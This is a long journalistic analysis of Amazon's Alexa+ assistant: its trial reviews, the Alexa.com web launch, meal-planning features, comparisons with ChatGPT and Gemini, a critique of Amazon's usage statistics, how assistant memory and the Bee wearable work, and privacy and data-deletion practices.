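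Sveum had told The Verge in June that nearly 90% of the announced features were live. The missing ones included grocery orders, spa bookings, personalized reminders, jumping to a favorite scene on Fire TV and using Alexa+ in a browser, which Sveum said would arrive over the following weeks and months. Amazon's public list of things to try with Alexa+ includes all of these without dates, so a customer could easily expect something that did not work yet. The New York Times reviewer wanted to hear a motivational speech and a loud "Eye of the Tiger" on entering a room in the morning, but a spokesperson said Amazon had not yet turned on the feature that senses people.

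Amazon fixed some problems during the trial. The New York Times reviewer had emailed Alexa+ a research paper to summarize and received an error message that it could not find the document. Uploads also failed for Consumer Reports at first, but they later worked, and Alexa+ read back an apple pie recipe from a photograph with every measurement right. Two weeks after that, it needed several prompts to find the recipe again. Alexa+ eventually recognized a motorized kitchen curtain after weeks of failing to.

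Panay described customer feedback as "overwhelmingly positive", but reviewers were less sure. Del Rey called the service "pretty good" and thought it would have been very good in 2023, soon after the first preview. The New York Times reviewer found it "too buggy and unreliable" to recommend and went back to the older Alexa. Consumer Reports' reviewer had spent two years moving his smart home away from Alexa and now stopped, though he still hated the app. Each reviewer tested the service in one household while the software was still changing, so the later, more favorable verdict may partly reflect fixes.

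The New York Times and Vox, which publishes The Verge, had agreed to supply Amazon with news for Alexa+. There is no obvious sign that these deals softened the reviews.

### Alexa.com appears in December

Amazon was slow to deliver the website, one of the things it had promised in February. GeekWire noted during its summer trial that the launch was late and asked Amazon for an update.

The trial also showed what a website might be for. GeekWire's writer photographed a poster for a Seattle makers' market while cycling and uploaded the picture to the Alexa app, which put the event on the calendar. The writer also forwarded an email from a daughter's school, and Alexa+ later told the family which supplies to bring on the first day. Both were useful, but Alexa+ had only the information the writer remembered to give it. Giving an assistant documents is awkward by voice, and the writer expected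 a website to make it easier.

Amazon quietly opened the site to some testers in December. Until then, Alexa.com had sent visitors to an information page. In *Alexa Plus’ website is live for some users*, Tuohy describes typing the address into her browser while logged in to Amazon and reaching a page much like the chat screen in the Alexa app. After a few setup steps, the page displayed a greeting with her name above a text box. It also showed recent conversations from her Echo devices, and her smart home controls responded promptly. A warning in small type at the bottom said that Alexa "may not always get it right".

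Tuohy had not spent long with the site, but she expected it to be a big upgrade over the app, which she called very clunky. She had also used an earlier Alexa website, which had no language model behind it, and still missed being able to delete smart home devices in bulk there. Amazon discontinued that site in 2022.

Amazon widened access to this existing site at CES in January. Thurrott's *Alexa+ Web App is Now Available for All Early Access Users* describes the release as an expansion from the December testers to everyone in the trial in the United States and Canada.

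GeekWire also got access in December, and its hands-on report is the more detailed of the two. In a few clicks, the writer changed the person responsible for a family reminder, along with its date and time, set it to repeat every week, and had Alexa follow up until somebody finished the job. The writer found this much easier than explaining the details aloud. Uploading, browsing and deleting files for Alexa+ was also much easier. Like the app, the site could switch lights and plugs on and off and show pictures from Ring cameras.

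The writer enjoyed all this but wondered how often they would go back. Three years after ChatGPT's release, they were in the habit of using Gemini, NotebookLM, Claude and Perplexity, and found it hard to imagine starting a chat at Alexa.com instead. They concluded that "family is why I'll use it", because Alexa already held the household's reminders and calendar, while the other tools were for work and individual tasks.

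## The launch of Alexa.com in January 2026

On Monday, 5 January, Amazon opened Alexa.com to everyone in the Early Access trial. A few testers had been using it since December. Amazon wrote in its announcement that the site "combines information with real-world actions". Customers could ask it to explain a difficult subject or help with homework, as with any chatbot, and could also use it to unlock the front door for a relative.

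At the same show, Amazon (2026) announced that Samsung would build Alexa+ into televisions, that BMW would put a version in some of its cars, and that Bosch would let people control one series of its coffee makers by voice. Panay told CNN, in an interview that Egypt Independent republished, that starting a coffee maker by voice was "rad", but that what changes the world is "that context between these devices".

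Amazon uses the term "persistent context" to mean that chats, preferences and settings carry over from one device to another. Rausch gave an example from home in Tom's Guide's *I asked the VP of Alexa+ about Amazon's AI* (2026). His daughter was studying for a chemistry test and wanted a list of the elements whose symbols don't match their names. Alexa+ listed them and wrote a quiz in the browser, and after dinner she took the quiz on the Echo Show in the kitchen. The anecdote comes from an executive talking about his own product, but it shows what Amazon wanted the site to offer households that already had an Echo.

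### Who could sign in

Reports of the launch differ on whether people needed an Amazon device. Engadget's *Amazon is rolling out Alexa+ for the web* (2026) and Gülen's *Amazon takes Alexa to the web with launch of Alexa.com* (2026) say they no longer did. But Notebookcheck's *Amazon brings Alexa+ to the web with Alexa.com*, from 21 January, lists at least one compatible device, such as an Echo Studio, a Fire TV or a Fire tablet, among the requirements.

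Customers did not need an Echo to sign in to Alexa.com. In its announcement, Amazon told customers with Early Access to visit the site while logged in to their Amazon account, and did not name a device. *Manage Your Lists with Alexa+ on Your Browser*, an Amazon help page from the trial, also requires only "an account that has Alexa+ Early Access".

Joining the Early Access trial was harder without a compatible Echo or Fire TV. Amazon's *Get Alexa+*, a sign-up page from before Alexa.com's launch, offered access to American customers who owned or bought one. People could also request access there with a personal email account, and the page did not list a device as a requirement for doing so. Amazon has not published how many people got in that way. Despite its headline, TechRadar's *Alexa+ launches on the web for everyone* described the program as geared to long-term Alexa users.

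Engadget was therefore right about the website, and Notebookcheck was probably describing how most people had gotten access. Someone without Amazon hardware who wanted to try Alexa.com that week, as they might try ChatGPT, had to request access and wait.

The remaining conditions were less of an obstacle. According to BGR's *Amazon Launches Alexa Plus For The Web* (2026), testers did not need Prime. Amazon's *Alexa+ Requirements* rules out business accounts, and Notebookcheck reported that the site did not yet support child profiles. The site was probably open to Canadian testers, although Notebookcheck wrote that Amazon was restricting it to the United States. The announcement covered everyone in the trial, and Thurrott noted that the trial included Canadians.

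### What people could do on the site

Tom's Guide's *Alexa+ on the web is surprisingly good*, a hands-on article from launch day, describes an uncluttered page with a large text box in the middle. Five tabs below the box were labeled Plan, Learn, Create, Shop and Find. Hovering over a tab brought up suggestions for things to ask. A column of icons on the left led to recent chats, smart home controls, the calendar and lists, and a further menu contained reminders and files.

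Clicking an icon opened a panel beside the chat, where customers could make changes themselves instead of typing a request. Amazon's *About Alexa+ on Your Browser* describes both methods for calendars, lists and reminders. For example, someone could ask Alexa+ to cancel an appointment, or open the calendar and delete the appointment there. Clicking is often quicker for a small correction and avoids the risk that a language model will misinterpret the request.

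The calendar panel marked each day with an event with a dot. Selecting an event showed its times, location and notes, and a menu for adding it to other shared calendars. Tom's Guide found that the recent chats section labelled every conversation with the device used. The page showed only the reviewer's own conversations until he moved a slider to include those of everyone else on the account. He could delete chats one at a time but not all at once.

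Customers could also upload images, PDFs and other documents for Alexa+ to summarize and keep for later questions. Amazon suggested using this for "life admin", such as taking dates from a children's soccer schedule or recalling when the dog was last vaccinated. Tom's Guide uploaded a school district's calendar and asked how many vacation days there were in January. Alexa+ answered two, New Year's Day and Martin Luther King Jr. Day, without mentioning that the calendar classed both as district closures rather than vacation days. The difference might not matter to a parent arranging childcare, since the children are at home either way.

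The smart home panel controlled lights, thermostats, locks and cameras. The Tom's Guide reviewer could create new routines in it, but could not view existing ones or add or remove devices. He also found no way to speak to the site through the computer's microphone, which he thought a loss for people with disabilities. Notebookcheck added that the site could not play music, the most common use of an Echo. Amazon exaggerated when it said the site brought "the full power of Alexa+" to the browser.

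When Tom's Guide asked Rausch whether these gaps would confuse people, he replied that Amazon did not feel it had to "do everything everywhere" and was content to refer customers to the best place for a job. He said the phone was the best place to edit routines, partly because people can carry it to the room where the routine will run. He added that people now create most routines by voice. This division is sensible, but it is hard to see why someone who can create a routine on the site shouldn't also be able to view it there.

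Alexa+ also connected to more outside companies than before. Gülen lists four additions: Angi for home services, Expedia for travel, Square for payments and Yelp for reviews. They joined partners such as OpenTable, Uber and the music generator Suno. iPhone in Canada's *Amazon Pushes Alexa Beyond Echo Devices With a Big Web Move* (2026) includes booking travel and finding restaurants among the uses of these connections. The bookings that reviewers tried during 2025 went wrong often enough that adding partners did not prove the assistant was more capable.

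Amazon redesigned the Alexa mobile app to match Alexa.com. GeekWire reported that the new version, released the same morning, kept an "Ask Alexa" prompt at the bottom of the screen, with personalized suggestions and shortcuts to devices. Chat had been one of many features in the old app, and the redesign made it the main one.

### A week of meals, from menu to stove

Amazon's most detailed examples concerned food. The company described two tasks that together cover the whole process from opening prompt to dinner, one starting with a request for a menu and the other with a recipe from the web.

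A parent could open Alexa.com and type a request for a week of breakfasts, lunches and dinners that are high in protein and avoid sugar and processed food, with lunches the children can take to school. Alexa+ would write the menu in the chat. If the parent had also found a curry recipe online, they could paste in the link and ask Alexa+ to adapt it to the family's dietary restrictions and save it in their recipe library.

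The parent then asks Alexa+ to put everything in a cart at Amazon Fresh or Whole Foods, grocery businesses that Amazon owns. For this step, the system has to call APIs as well as write text. If the recipe requires two cloves of garlic, for example, the system needs to find a product that the shop sells and choose a quantity. Amazon describes the resulting cart as "ready to order", so the parent would still be able to review it before buying.

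Alexa+ can also put a recipe's ingredients on a shopping list instead of in a cart, so the parent can cross off whatever is already in the kitchen before buying anything. According to Amazon, they can then select an item on the list and click "Shop" to have Alexa+ look for it.

On the night of the curry, the parent asks the Echo Show in the kitchen for the recipe. Alexa+ goes through it step by step and sets the timers, so the parent doesn't have to type with messy hands. The parent typed the meal plan on another device but doesn't have to copy the recipe to the Echo Show.

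Amazon wrote that the meal planner turns "hours of work into minutes", but published no test of it. The cart most needs checking because a mistake there could be more serious than a menu with too little protein. A sauce containing peanuts, for example, could be dangerous for a child with an allergy. Alexa+ had already tried to sell a New York Times reviewer the wrong box grater. Amazon also did not explain how Alexa+ would find out what food a family already had, so the parent could easily buy duplicates.

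TechRadar wrote that Alexa+ would also check the family calendar to keep the meal plan from clashing with busy nights. The example in Amazon's announcement does not include a calendar check.

Tom's Guide tried a much smaller version of the task by asking what to make with leftover cauliflower. Alexa+ offered several recipes with instructions, but no links to the sites they came from. The reviewer called this a disservice to the people who wrote the recipes. Without links, cooks also can't check the original to see whether Alexa+ changed an amount or left out a step.

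### Alexa.com beside ChatGPT and Gemini

As a general chatbot, Alexa.com was behind ChatGPT and Gemini, which OpenAI and Google had been improving for years. BGR noted that Alexa.com had no voice mode and no option for deeper thinking, which gives a model more time to reason before it answers. BGR could not tell whether Alexa+ would help with programming or produce deep research reports, which are long documents compiled from many sources. These features were already established in ChatGPT and Gemini.

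Alexa.com had no voice mode, which is odd for an assistant that began as a voice. The lack of an option for deeper thinking is easier to explain, because Amazon's engineers had turned off written reasoning in the customer version of Alexa+ after finding that it made people wait too long for a reply. Someone typing a hard question into a browser might have been willing to wait, but the site used a system that Amazon had tuned for people speaking to Alexa at home.

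BGR also doubted whether Alexa+ could generate images as easily as its rivals. Amazon listed creating images among the uses of the browser version before that version was available. The site's later welcome page, *Alexa+ at your fingertips*, lists it as well, but neither page indicates how good the images were.

Alexa+ had its clearest advantage in the home, at least over ChatGPT. Millions of households had already connected their lamps, locks and cameras to Alexa, and OpenAI had no comparable system of its own. The advantage over Google was smaller because Google also sold smart speakers, and Gemini could control devices that people had linked to their Google accounts. For many families, the choice would depend on which company's speaker they had bought years earlier.

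Shared family use was another strength. A chatbot account usually belongs to one person, but anyone in the household can use an Echo Show in the kitchen. With Alexa.com, a parent at work could correct the soccer schedule, and the rest of the family would see the change at home. TechRadar thought Alexa+ was aimed more directly at everyday users than its rivals, which focused on more advanced reasoning and creative work, while Alexa+ handled tasks such as reminding people of dentist appointments.

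Amazon could also connect a conversation directly to its own shops. BGR observed that this helps only people who are happy to buy their groceries from Amazon. ChatGPT had offered a similar feature since December, taking grocery orders through the delivery company Instacart.

Email and documents were Amazon's weakest area and Google's strongest. T3's *Alexa Plus finally appears online*, written during the December preview, described Gemini's connection to the user's Google account as something Amazon would like to match. Amazon has no popular office suite or consumer email service, so, as Gülen explained, Alexa+ depended on people to forward their messages and upload their files. For example, if a school emails parents that the spring concert has moved to Thursday, Gemini can find the message in a parent's Gmail account, but Alexa+ doesn't have the new date until someone forwards the email.

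That is a lot to ask of busy parents, the people Amazon most wanted to help. It also made existing habits harder to change, because people like GeekWire's reviewer, who was used to other AI tools, had to form a new habit and keep giving Amazon information that a competitor might already have.

The CNN article in Egypt Independent compared Alexa.com to the web browsers released by OpenAI and Perplexity, another AI company. The comparison is a little misleading, because those browsers let people visit any website with a chatbot available, while Alexa.com is a single website that opens in an ordinary browser. Customers didn't have to adopt a new browser to use Alexa.com, but they would also use it for less of their day.

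### Twice, three times and five times as much

Amazon supported the launch with figures from the trial: "twice the conversations, three times the purchases, five times the recipe requests". These figures cover Alexa+ as a whole, and none is specific to Alexa.com. Nearly all of that use must have come from Echo devices and the app, because most testers could not open the website until the morning of the launch.

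The announcement doesn't give a baseline for these numbers. They make sense only as averages per customer, because the number of people with Alexa+ had risen at least a hundredfold since May, so total conversations would have far more than doubled. TechRadar read them as averages per customer, compared with the older Alexa. Gülen, drawing on an interview Rausch gave to TechCrunch, named the same baseline. BGR took the numbers as growth since the launch of Alexa+.

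The numbers also varied between reports. Amazon's announcement gave twice as many conversations, while Gülen's article gave an increase of two to three times. GeekWire applied the same range to "engagement", which could include much more than conversation. Gülen reported that heavy users of smart home devices were controlling them 50% more, while Tom's Guide attributed an increase of more than 50% to Alexa+ users in general. An increase among heavy users would be weak evidence of how people with few devices use them.

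Amazon has not said what it counts as a conversation. The Verge reviewer's dozen attempts to run a bathroom fan could count as one conversation or twelve, so repeated attempts at one task could look like higher engagement. "Purchases" could mean orders, items or dollars. If people used Alexa+ to buy things they would otherwise have bought in Amazon's shopping app, purchases through Alexa could triple without increasing Amazon's total sales.

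Recipe requests had the largest increase, but they may also have started from the smallest base. Nobody outside Amazon knows whether they did. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 households together ask the older Alexa for 20 recipes a month, which is an average of one request per household about every four years. If requests rise fivefold, to 100 a month, each household asks once every ten months on average. Amazon could truthfully report a fivefold increase even though hardly anyone would be cooking with Alexa.

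Who is included can distort an average even when nobody changes their habits. In another invented group, of 100 customers, 20 enthusiasts each have 20 conversations a week with the older Alexa and the other 80 customers have five each, so the average is eight. The enthusiasts then volunteer for Alexa+ and still have 20 conversations a week. If that figure is compared with the old average of eight, Alexa+ appears to have raised conversations to two and a half times their earlier level, which is within the range Rausch gave.

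Amazon could avoid this error by comparing the same customers before and after they switched. It may well have done so, but it has not published its method. Even that comparison would still include the effect of novelty, because people try more things with a new assistant than they will a year later. December purchases would also look high next to an ordinary month's, and Amazon did not specify the period it used.

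The selection of testers matters especially for recipes. The first people admitted to the trial all had an Echo Show, which has a screen, and a recipe is much easier to follow on a screen than to remember from a speaker. If Amazon compared them with all users of the older Alexa, including people with only a small speaker, some of the fivefold increase would come from the screens.

By January the trial had tens of millions of customers, too many for enthusiasts to dominate it as they do in the invented group. Reviewers also found Alexa+ far easier to talk to, so some increase in how much people talk to it is likely. But three multiples without a starting point don't show how large the increase was or whether it would last.

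### The 97% of devices

Rausch also said that 97% of devices could run Alexa+. Stuff (2026) quoted his wording as "devices we ever shipped" and explained that the figure is a share of units sold, not models. It covers only Amazon's own hardware. As of the sign-up page, Amazon did not support Alexa+ on other companies' products with Alexa built in.

The other 3% comes to about 18 million devices if the base is the 600 million that Amazon usually cites. Amazon named the first Echo, the first Echo Dot and the first two versions of the Echo Show among the models that would stay on the older Alexa. Stuff also listed the second-generation Echo, which is not on Amazon's earlier list. According to the internal documents from 2024, 3.8 million people had devices that were too old. That figure is compatible with 18 million devices, because many old speakers are no longer in use and some people own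 several.

Amazon's 97% figure may understate the share of working devices that could run Alexa+, since the oldest devices are the most likely to have broken. It is the most believable of Amazon's figures and the easiest to misunderstand, because it measures how many devices can run the software, not how many do or how well. It has almost no bearing on Alexa.com, which people could use without any of the devices.

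Rausch's figure for satisfaction was less firm. Gülen reported his claim that the share of people who tried Alexa+ and then opted out was in the low single digits, or "effectively … almost none", and that online forums over-represented complaints. He may be right about the forums, since satisfied customers seldom post. But 3% of a hypothetical 20 million customers would be 600,000 people. The opt-out rate also leaves out people who kept Alexa+ but complained about it or used it less.

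### The claim that "no other AI" can do it

Rausch's boldest statistic was that 76% of what customers did with Alexa+ was something "no other AI can do". Gülen took the quotation from the TechCrunch interview. GeekWire heard almost the same claim in its own interview, so it is unlikely to be a reporter's mistake.

It is unclear whether the 76% is a share of requests, conversations or minutes of use, which would give very different results. Switching off a light takes a second and planning a holiday might take half an hour, but each could count as one conversation. Amazon has not published the list of tasks it included in the 76%, named the other AI systems it compared, or said whether anyone tested those systems on the same tasks.

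According to GeekWire, Rausch had in mind controlling devices, managing home and family logistics, and completing tasks with several steps across different services and screens. The first is a problem for the claim because the older Alexa could already turn on a lamp, and so can Google's assistant. If ordinary smart home commands make up much of the 76%, the figure mostly reflects people using Alexa as they always had.

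Rausch was right in a narrower sense, because ChatGPT can't turn on a family's hall lamp if the family has linked that lamp only to Alexa. But a rival might be capable of the task and lack only permission to reach the device. This is a real commercial advantage for Amazon, but "no other AI can do" is a misleading description of it.

The example Rausch gave TechCrunch was worse for his case. As Gülen retells it, a customer sends Alexa+ a photograph of an old family recipe, talks about it while cooking, and substitutes whatever ingredients are in the house. ChatGPT had been able to read photographs since 2023, and chatbots are good at suggesting a replacement for an ingredient like buttermilk. Alexa+ could add the recipe to a family library and display it on the Echo Show, which is convenient, but a competitor could easily do most of the task.

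Rausch also suggested that the other 24%, the uses that other AI systems could handle, showed people starting to bring such tasks to Alexa+ instead. A single percentage can't show such a shift. Suppose a customer makes 100 requests to Alexa+ in a week, 24 of them ordinary chatbot questions, and asks ChatGPT another 200 questions. If the customer asks ChatGPT 400 questions the following week and uses Alexa+ as before, Amazon's figure is still 24%. To detect a shift, Amazon would have to know what its customers were doing on other companies' sites, or at least show that the 24% had been growing.

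## Amazon's plan to give Alexa a better memory

At CES, Panay and Rausch told CNN how Amazon intended to make Alexa stand out from ChatGPT and Gemini. As Eadicicco summarized the plan, Alexa would remember things about people the way a close friend or relative does. Panay said Amazon would compete on context, meaning information from the Amazon devices and services customers already use, and on Alexa's ability to act on it. He said the company wasn't racing to build the most advanced model.

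Amazon was already making this argument in February 2025, when Eadicicco's *Amazon’s Alexa is getting a major upgrade for the AI chatbot era* reported that the company was promoting personal context as a key difference from chatbots like ChatGPT, and that Apple and Google were taking a similar approach. The argument became more important when Alexa.com opened, because people using Alexa+ in a browser could now open a stronger general chatbot in another tab.

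### A dog harness and five restaurants

Panay gave CNN two examples from home. In one, he told Alexa he needed a new harness for his dog. By the time he finished walking the dog, options were waiting on his Echo Show.

To do this, the system has to store the request after the conversation ends, search Amazon's shop, and send the results to the right screen. To choose a suitable harness, it would also need the dog's size, perhaps from an earlier order or something Panay had said. CNN didn't report whether the harnesses were the right size.

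The task needs very little memory. A walk might last half an hour, and an assistant with no information about the dog could still search for "dog harness" and show the results. The example mostly shows how useful it is for Amazon to have a screen in the customer's home as well as a shop.

In the other, harder example, Panay's family couldn't agree on where to have dinner, so he asked Alexa for the top five places they had wanted to go the last time they were looking. Alexa told him which ones they had already visited, suggested similar restaurants and offered to book a table.

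Here the system must have stored the earlier conversation, or at least the resulting list, with a date. It has to identify the conversation that "last time" refers to, retrieve the five names and compare them with a record of where the family has eaten. Then it has to search for similar places and, if the family accepts, call a booking service.

Keeping a record of restaurant visits is the difficult part. Alexa+ could draw on a reservation it made, an entry in a linked calendar, or someone's remark about the food. But a reservation doesn't prove that anyone turned up, and a family that walks into a pizzeria without booking may leave no record. CNN didn't report how Alexa got the information in Panay's case.

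### How an assistant remembers

A language model's parameters don't change when a customer talks to it, so the model by itself retains nothing from one chat to the next. An assistant's memory is therefore a store of information outside the model, plus software that selects items from the store and adds them to the prompt.

The user can add information to the store by asking the assistant to save it, as in "remember that my locker number is 214", or by uploading documents. The system can also extract facts from ordinary conversation, often by having a model read the chat and write short statements such as "the daughter doesn't like mushrooms". This last method takes the least effort from the user but is the easiest to get wrong, since the system can mistake a joke or a guest's preference for a lasting fact about the family.

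The system can't put everything it has stored into every prompt. A household that has three 200-word conversations a day would accumulate about 219,000 words in a year, almost none of them relevant to a request to turn on a lamp. Extra facts in the prompt can also make a model less accurate, as Tran's engineers found.

To solve this, many assistants search by meaning. Software converts each stored item into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts the new request in the same way and compares the lists, often by treating them as arrows and using the cosine of the angle between them as a similarity score. A score near 1 means the texts have similar meanings, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The few items with the highest scores go into the prompt. For "what should I cook tonight?", the fact about mushrooms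 should score higher than a frequent flyer number.

Similarity is not enough for Panay's restaurant question, because "last time" depends on a date. A practical system also has to filter by time, person and type of information, and replace old facts. If the daughter starts eating mushrooms but the old statement stays in the store, the model may receive two contradictory statements.

### What Alexa+ stores

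Amazon has documented all of these kinds of memory for Alexa+. A feature called Remember This saves notes at the customer's request. According to Amazon's *About Remember This with Alexa+*, customers can save any number of notes and search them by subject or time, for example by asking what they told Alexa to remember last week. To change a note, they ask for it and then give the correction, such as "Change my son's shoe size to 7." The older Alexa also had a feature called Remember This, which Digital Trends reported on when it reached American users.

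Learning preferences from conversation is closer to what Panay described. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, as of May 2026, give the example of a customer who mentions liking Thai food. Alexa may remember that preference and use it when the customer later asks for a restaurant. In *The Virtual Spring Clean*, Nichol (2026) interviewed Allison Siperco, who manages Alexa in Canada. Siperco said Alexa stores such preferences as "Memories" and uses them in later recipes and shopping lists. She said it can also pick up habits, so someone who keeps asking about an umbrella before leaving home will start to get the suggestion on rainy days. The interview was promotional and came with a contest to win an Echo, so it is better evidence of how Amazon intended the feature to work than of how well it worked.

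When customers upload a file, Alexa+ extracts the text or a description of the images and stores it with the original. Amazon says a later question about Italian food may bring up a meatball recipe the customer once shared, even if the customer doesn't mention the file. This retrieval step can fail, as it did with Consumer Reports' apple pie recipe.

Much of the context comes from other parts of Amazon's business, including order history and the songs a customer has played on Amazon Music, according to the FAQ. If someone turns down a connected thermostat by hand, Alexa may receive the new temperature. Customers can also link an email account so that Alexa+ can draft and send messages. Amazon then stores information from their emails, such as contacts and upcoming events. This reduces the need to forward every message, although the FAQ doesn't describe anything as broad as searching an inbox.

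In July 2026, *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* (Bonnett, 2026) reported that Alexa+ could recall personal details and preferences from conversations days or even weeks earlier. The article recommends features and doesn't measure how often they work. Like the FAQ and Siperco, though, it indicates that Alexa+ was keeping information from ordinary conversations by mid-2026.

### One account, several people

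Panay compares Alexa to a friend. A friend usually notices who is talking, but an Echo in a kitchen takes requests from parents, children and guests, all on one Amazon account.

Amazon warns that anyone using a device logged in to the account can access Remember This notes. This is convenient for a shoe size or a Wi-Fi password, but a problem for secrets such as a surprise party. One of Amazon's sample questions is "What do you remember about my mom's birthday party?", and a mother who lives in the same house could ask about the party too. The slider on Alexa.com that displays everyone's chats creates the same problem.

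Amazon's main way of telling people apart is voice ID. When a customer enrolls, Amazon builds an acoustic model of their voice and stores it in the cloud. Some Echo Show models can also use their cameras to recognize faces, a feature called visual ID. According to Amazon, voice ID lets Alexa choose music that suits the speaker rather than whatever the household has been playing. Amazon's *Manage Your Calendar with Alexa+* explains that people with their own profiles can link personal calendars and keep a shared family calendar.

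Amazon acknowledges that Alexa may fail to recognize a child's voice and so not provide the children's version or its parental controls, unless a parent has turned on that version for the whole device. Alexa could also confuse two adults and attribute one's diet to the other, which matters more when the diet is for an allergy.

Voice ID also conflicts with the strictest privacy setting. If customers choose not to save any voice recordings, Amazon deletes the voice IDs on their account. A family that chooses this setting therefore loses the main tool for keeping its members' preferences separate.

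### Whether Alexa's memory is more personal

OpenAI gave its assistant a memory before Amazon did. It began testing the feature in ChatGPT in February 2024 and let it draw on a user's past chats from April 2025. Eadicicco pointed out that ChatGPT and Gemini could remember context from previous conversations, and that Google also offered to find tickets, book restaurants and call shops to check whether they had an item. Apple was planning a more personal Siri, based partly on Google's Gemini models.

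Panay nevertheless insisted that Alexa was more personal than its competitors because it combined memory with the ability to carry out tasks. Google's list of tasks weakens this argument. Whether Alexa's memory is more personal depends on what information each company has about its users.

For a household with many connected devices, Amazon has information that OpenAI lacks, such as when the lights usually go off and which dog food the family orders. But someone who has spent three years asking ChatGPT about their job, health and relationships has given OpenAI a more intimate record than a list of purchases. Google may have that person's email, photos and calendar. If they also let Google keep their location history, it could have a better record of their restaurant visits than Alexa does, which would make Google better suited to Panay's example.

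Alexa+ can also become less personal when a household shares it, because it has to keep working out whose preference it is storing, which ChatGPT rarely has to do.

Panay supported his claim with two anecdotes. A proper test would give the assistants the same facts over several weeks, change some of them, and count how often each assistant used the right fact for the right person. Without such a test, the evidence supports at most the claim that Alexa+ has an advantage in remembering things about the home, for families who already run their homes through Alexa.

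Panay seemed sincerely enthusiastic about the idea, telling CNN, "The more she knows about me, the better." Many customers would disagree. Amazon's next step in 2026 was to extend Alexa's memory to conversations that didn't involve Alexa.

### Bee and conversations outside the home

An Echo sends Amazon only what it picks up after the wake word or in the short period for follow-up requests, so most of what people discuss never reaches Alexa's memory. According to Shein (2025), Amazon bought a company called Bee in July 2025. Bee's wristband could fill this gap because it records conversations and turns them into summaries, reminders and suggested tasks.

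Eadicicco wore a Bee for a day, and it made a to-do list from the recordings and other information she had let it use, including her location and her iPhone's Reminders app. Amazon wrote in January 2026 that Bee could also look for patterns in months of conversations, emails, calendar entries and health data, such as commitments "you make on Mondays that disappear by Fridays".

Rausch told CNN that Amazon planned to combine Bee's abilities with Alexa's and called the wristband "a good set of signs" for 2026. He was vague about how, and Amazon declined to give GeekWire any details.

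Amazon (2026) connected Bee to Alexa+ on 15 October, when it announced two new Bee devices, Frontier, which is worn on the wrist or clothing, and Eclipse, which attaches to the back of a phone. Customers who link Bee to Alexa+ can ask Alexa for a meeting summary, their tasks, or the name of a book a friend recommended. The devices cost $74.99 and $99.99, and the link to Alexa+ requires a separate subscription, according to *Amazon Unveils Bee Frontier and Bee Eclipse AI Devices Starting at $74.99* (Levytam, 2026). Telecompaper's *Amazon launches new Bee personal AI devices with Pro subscription* lists the Bee Pro subscription at $12 a month.

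This was the clearest case of Amazon delivering a memory feature that an executive had hinted at in January. It was for a small group, since customers had to buy a device, pay every month and be willing to record other people. The rest of Alexa's memory in late 2026 consisted of the notes, preferences, files and shared context that Amazon had already been building.

How well Alexa remembers conversations depends on how well the system understands them. Tech Edition (2025) reported criticism of the accuracy of Bee's audio analysis at the time of the purchase. If Bee attributes a promise to the wrong speaker, Alexa may remind its owner to do something someone else agreed to do.

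### What customers can view and delete

Amazon gives customers many controls over what Alexa+ stores, but deleting one kind of information often leaves another in place. Amazon's *Manage Remember This with Alexa+* explains how to archive notes, individually or all at once, but doesn't mention deleting them. *Review or Delete Attachments Uploaded to Alexa+* explains how to delete files, but the FAQ says Amazon may keep information it took from them.

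| Information | What customers can do | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Voice recordings, transcripts and typed requests | View and delete them, or have Amazon delete them after 3 or 18 months | Preferences, attachments, and records of actions and product searches |
| Remember This notes | View and archive them | The archived notes, since the instructions don't mention deletion |
| Uploaded files | View, download and delete them | Extracted text, image descriptions and summaries |
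| Voice ID | Delete it, or leave it unused for 18 months | Recordings of ordinary requests that Amazon used to build it |
| Smart home history | View the last 30 days, and delete the history at once or after 3 or 18 months | Device names and types, and sometimes general patterns of use |

The first row matters most for Amazon's plan. Suppose a customer mentions an illness to Alexa+, regrets it and deletes the conversation. Amazon removes the recording and the transcript, but under the FAQ, it may keep "information relevant to you" from the conversation to continue personalizing Alexa's answers. The customer could reasonably think that deleting the conversation had also removed the information about the illness.

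Siperco advised customers to tell Alexa when a preference that Alexa+ has picked up by itself has changed. This is easy when the customer has noticed the mistake, but it is little help to someone who wants to find out what Alexa has inferred about them.

People could tell the older Alexa to "delete everything I said today" after turning on a setting, but Amazon's *Ask Alexa to Delete Your Voice History* says that this doesn't work with Alexa+. Customers have to use the app or a settings page instead. It is odd that an assistant able to book a taxi by voice can't delete recordings the same way, though a deletion caused by a misheard command would be difficult to undo.

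### Recordings, transcripts and the cloud

CNN asked Panay how Amazon would respond to privacy concerns. He said Amazon gives customers choice and mentioned that they can change how long it saves recordings and transcripts. He also said that people sometimes change their minds about privacy when a product is useful enough, and then "the narrative changes quickly".

Customers can tell Amazon not to save any voice recordings, but it still keeps the transcripts and typed requests for 30 days after the last interaction in a chat. Amazon says this lets customers review their requests and helps improve the service. If customers choose automatic deletion after 3 or 18 months, that period also starts from the last request in a chat, so returning to an old conversation keeps all of it for longer. Amazon may also keep using systems it has already trained on a customer's data after it deletes the data.

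Customers with some Echo models used to be able to have their speech processed on the device, so that the recording stayed in the home. Amazon withdrew this option on 28 March 2025, three days before the Alexa+ trial began. tmguide's *amazon is removing this privacy feature from its echo smart speakers* attributes the change to Alexa+, but it is an unsigned repost of a technology article and therefore a weak source. According to Amazon's own FAQ, a recording goes to the cloud when people speak to Alexa. Some Echo devices can still switch on a lamp without an internet connection, but they send Amazon the recording once the connection returns.

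Large language models usually need far more computing power than a small speaker has, so Alexa+ could hardly work without processing requests on Amazon's servers. But this doesn't explain why customers who were staying with the older Alexa should lose the option.

Employees or contractors may also review some of the data. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* mentions reports that human reviewers had listened to Alexa recordings, and says Amazon let customers opt out only after a backlash. Amazon now discloses in the FAQ that people review "an extremely small sample" of interactions to help train its models. For example, a reviewer might find that Alexa misheard "Austin" as "Boston." Customers can change how Amazon uses their recordings for this purpose.

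### The children's recordings case

Amazon's record on deleting user data gives critics reason to be suspicious. In 2023, it agreed to pay $25 million to settle a case that the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice brought over children's use of Alexa. The agencies alleged that Amazon had kept children's voice recordings indefinitely by default and had failed to remove transcripts from all of its databases when parents asked it to. Amazon denied breaking the law.

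The transcripts are the part relevant to the memory plan. A parent who deleted a recording would expect the transcript to be deleted too. Amazon now discloses that some information remains after a deletion, which is an important difference, but customers have to read a long FAQ to learn this.

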